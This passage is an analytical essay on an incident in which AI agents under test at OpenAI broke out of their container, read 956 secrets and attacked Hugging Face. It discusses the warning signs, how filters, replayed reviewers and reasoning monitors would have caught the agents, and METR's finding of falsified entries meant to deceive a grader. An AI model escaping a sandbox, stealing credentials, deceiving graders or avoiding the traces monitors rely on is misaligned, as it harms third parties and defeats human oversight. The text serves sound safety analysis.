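The alert that finally led OpenAI to the cause came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's secure stores and took full control of a machine outside their container. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack, and Willison reports that this was how OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

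### Two ways to read it

The incident offers a good deal of support for the reply. The agents needed thousands of trials, brought down a server and wrote their plans in its storage. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs more than six weeks before the break-in and received a correct alert two weeks before it. If they had stopped the run on 27 June and investigated the message board, they might well have prevented the attack.

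A critic can reply that the agents still got in despite all these traces. OpenAI had specialist security staff and monitoring tools, and knew it was testing systems' ability to attack software. Its staff identified the message board, but OpenAI resumed the tests without making sure that agents could not build another. The traces alone did not limit how much the agents could experiment.

Both accounts are right about the facts. The incident supports premises 2 and 3. Premise 4 was false at OpenAI between May and July 2026, so the strong version of the reply failed in this case. The weak version, that an attempt would give warning, was correct, but the warning did not help Hugging Face.

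### How far the case generalises

OpenAI had reduced its safeguards to measure what the models could do. It says that its production safeguards would have flagged the activity. As evidence, it reports that the filters it uses for customers would have marked ExploitGym responses as unsafe, and that an automatic reviewer, which checks actions that need special permission, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI replayed. It also reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the test fell to less than 1% of its original level when they ran with the instructions and software used in its coding product.

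The first of these is weak evidence that the safeguards would have detected an escape. A filter that flags hacking will flag an agent doing an assigned hacking test, whether or not the agent stays in its sandbox. The reviewer's results are more relevant, but like Anthropic's results for auto mode, they come from replays rather than live tests. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now uses on agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

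An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. Responders confirmed on 27 June that the activity was real, so this rule would probably have stopped the run if they had classed the alert as serious.

The agents were also far from superhuman. They crashed their own runs, impersonated one another by accident and spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. OpenAI describes the main model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has released to the public. As with Thompson's circuit, a better reasoner might need fewer trials.

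The agents did not try very hard to hide from people. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR studied contained falsified entries, but those it found were small tests of a technique for deceiving the grader, and the preparations remained visible in the record. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about escaping human notice. Exceptions included an agent that labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as "isolated diagnostics". METR warns that its AI analysts could have missed subtler deception.

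A system trying to hide from its operators would probably not have overloaded a server or posted its plans in readable folder names, so it would have left fewer traces than these agents did. But it would also have had to give up much of the open communication that let hundreds of agents learn from one another's failures.
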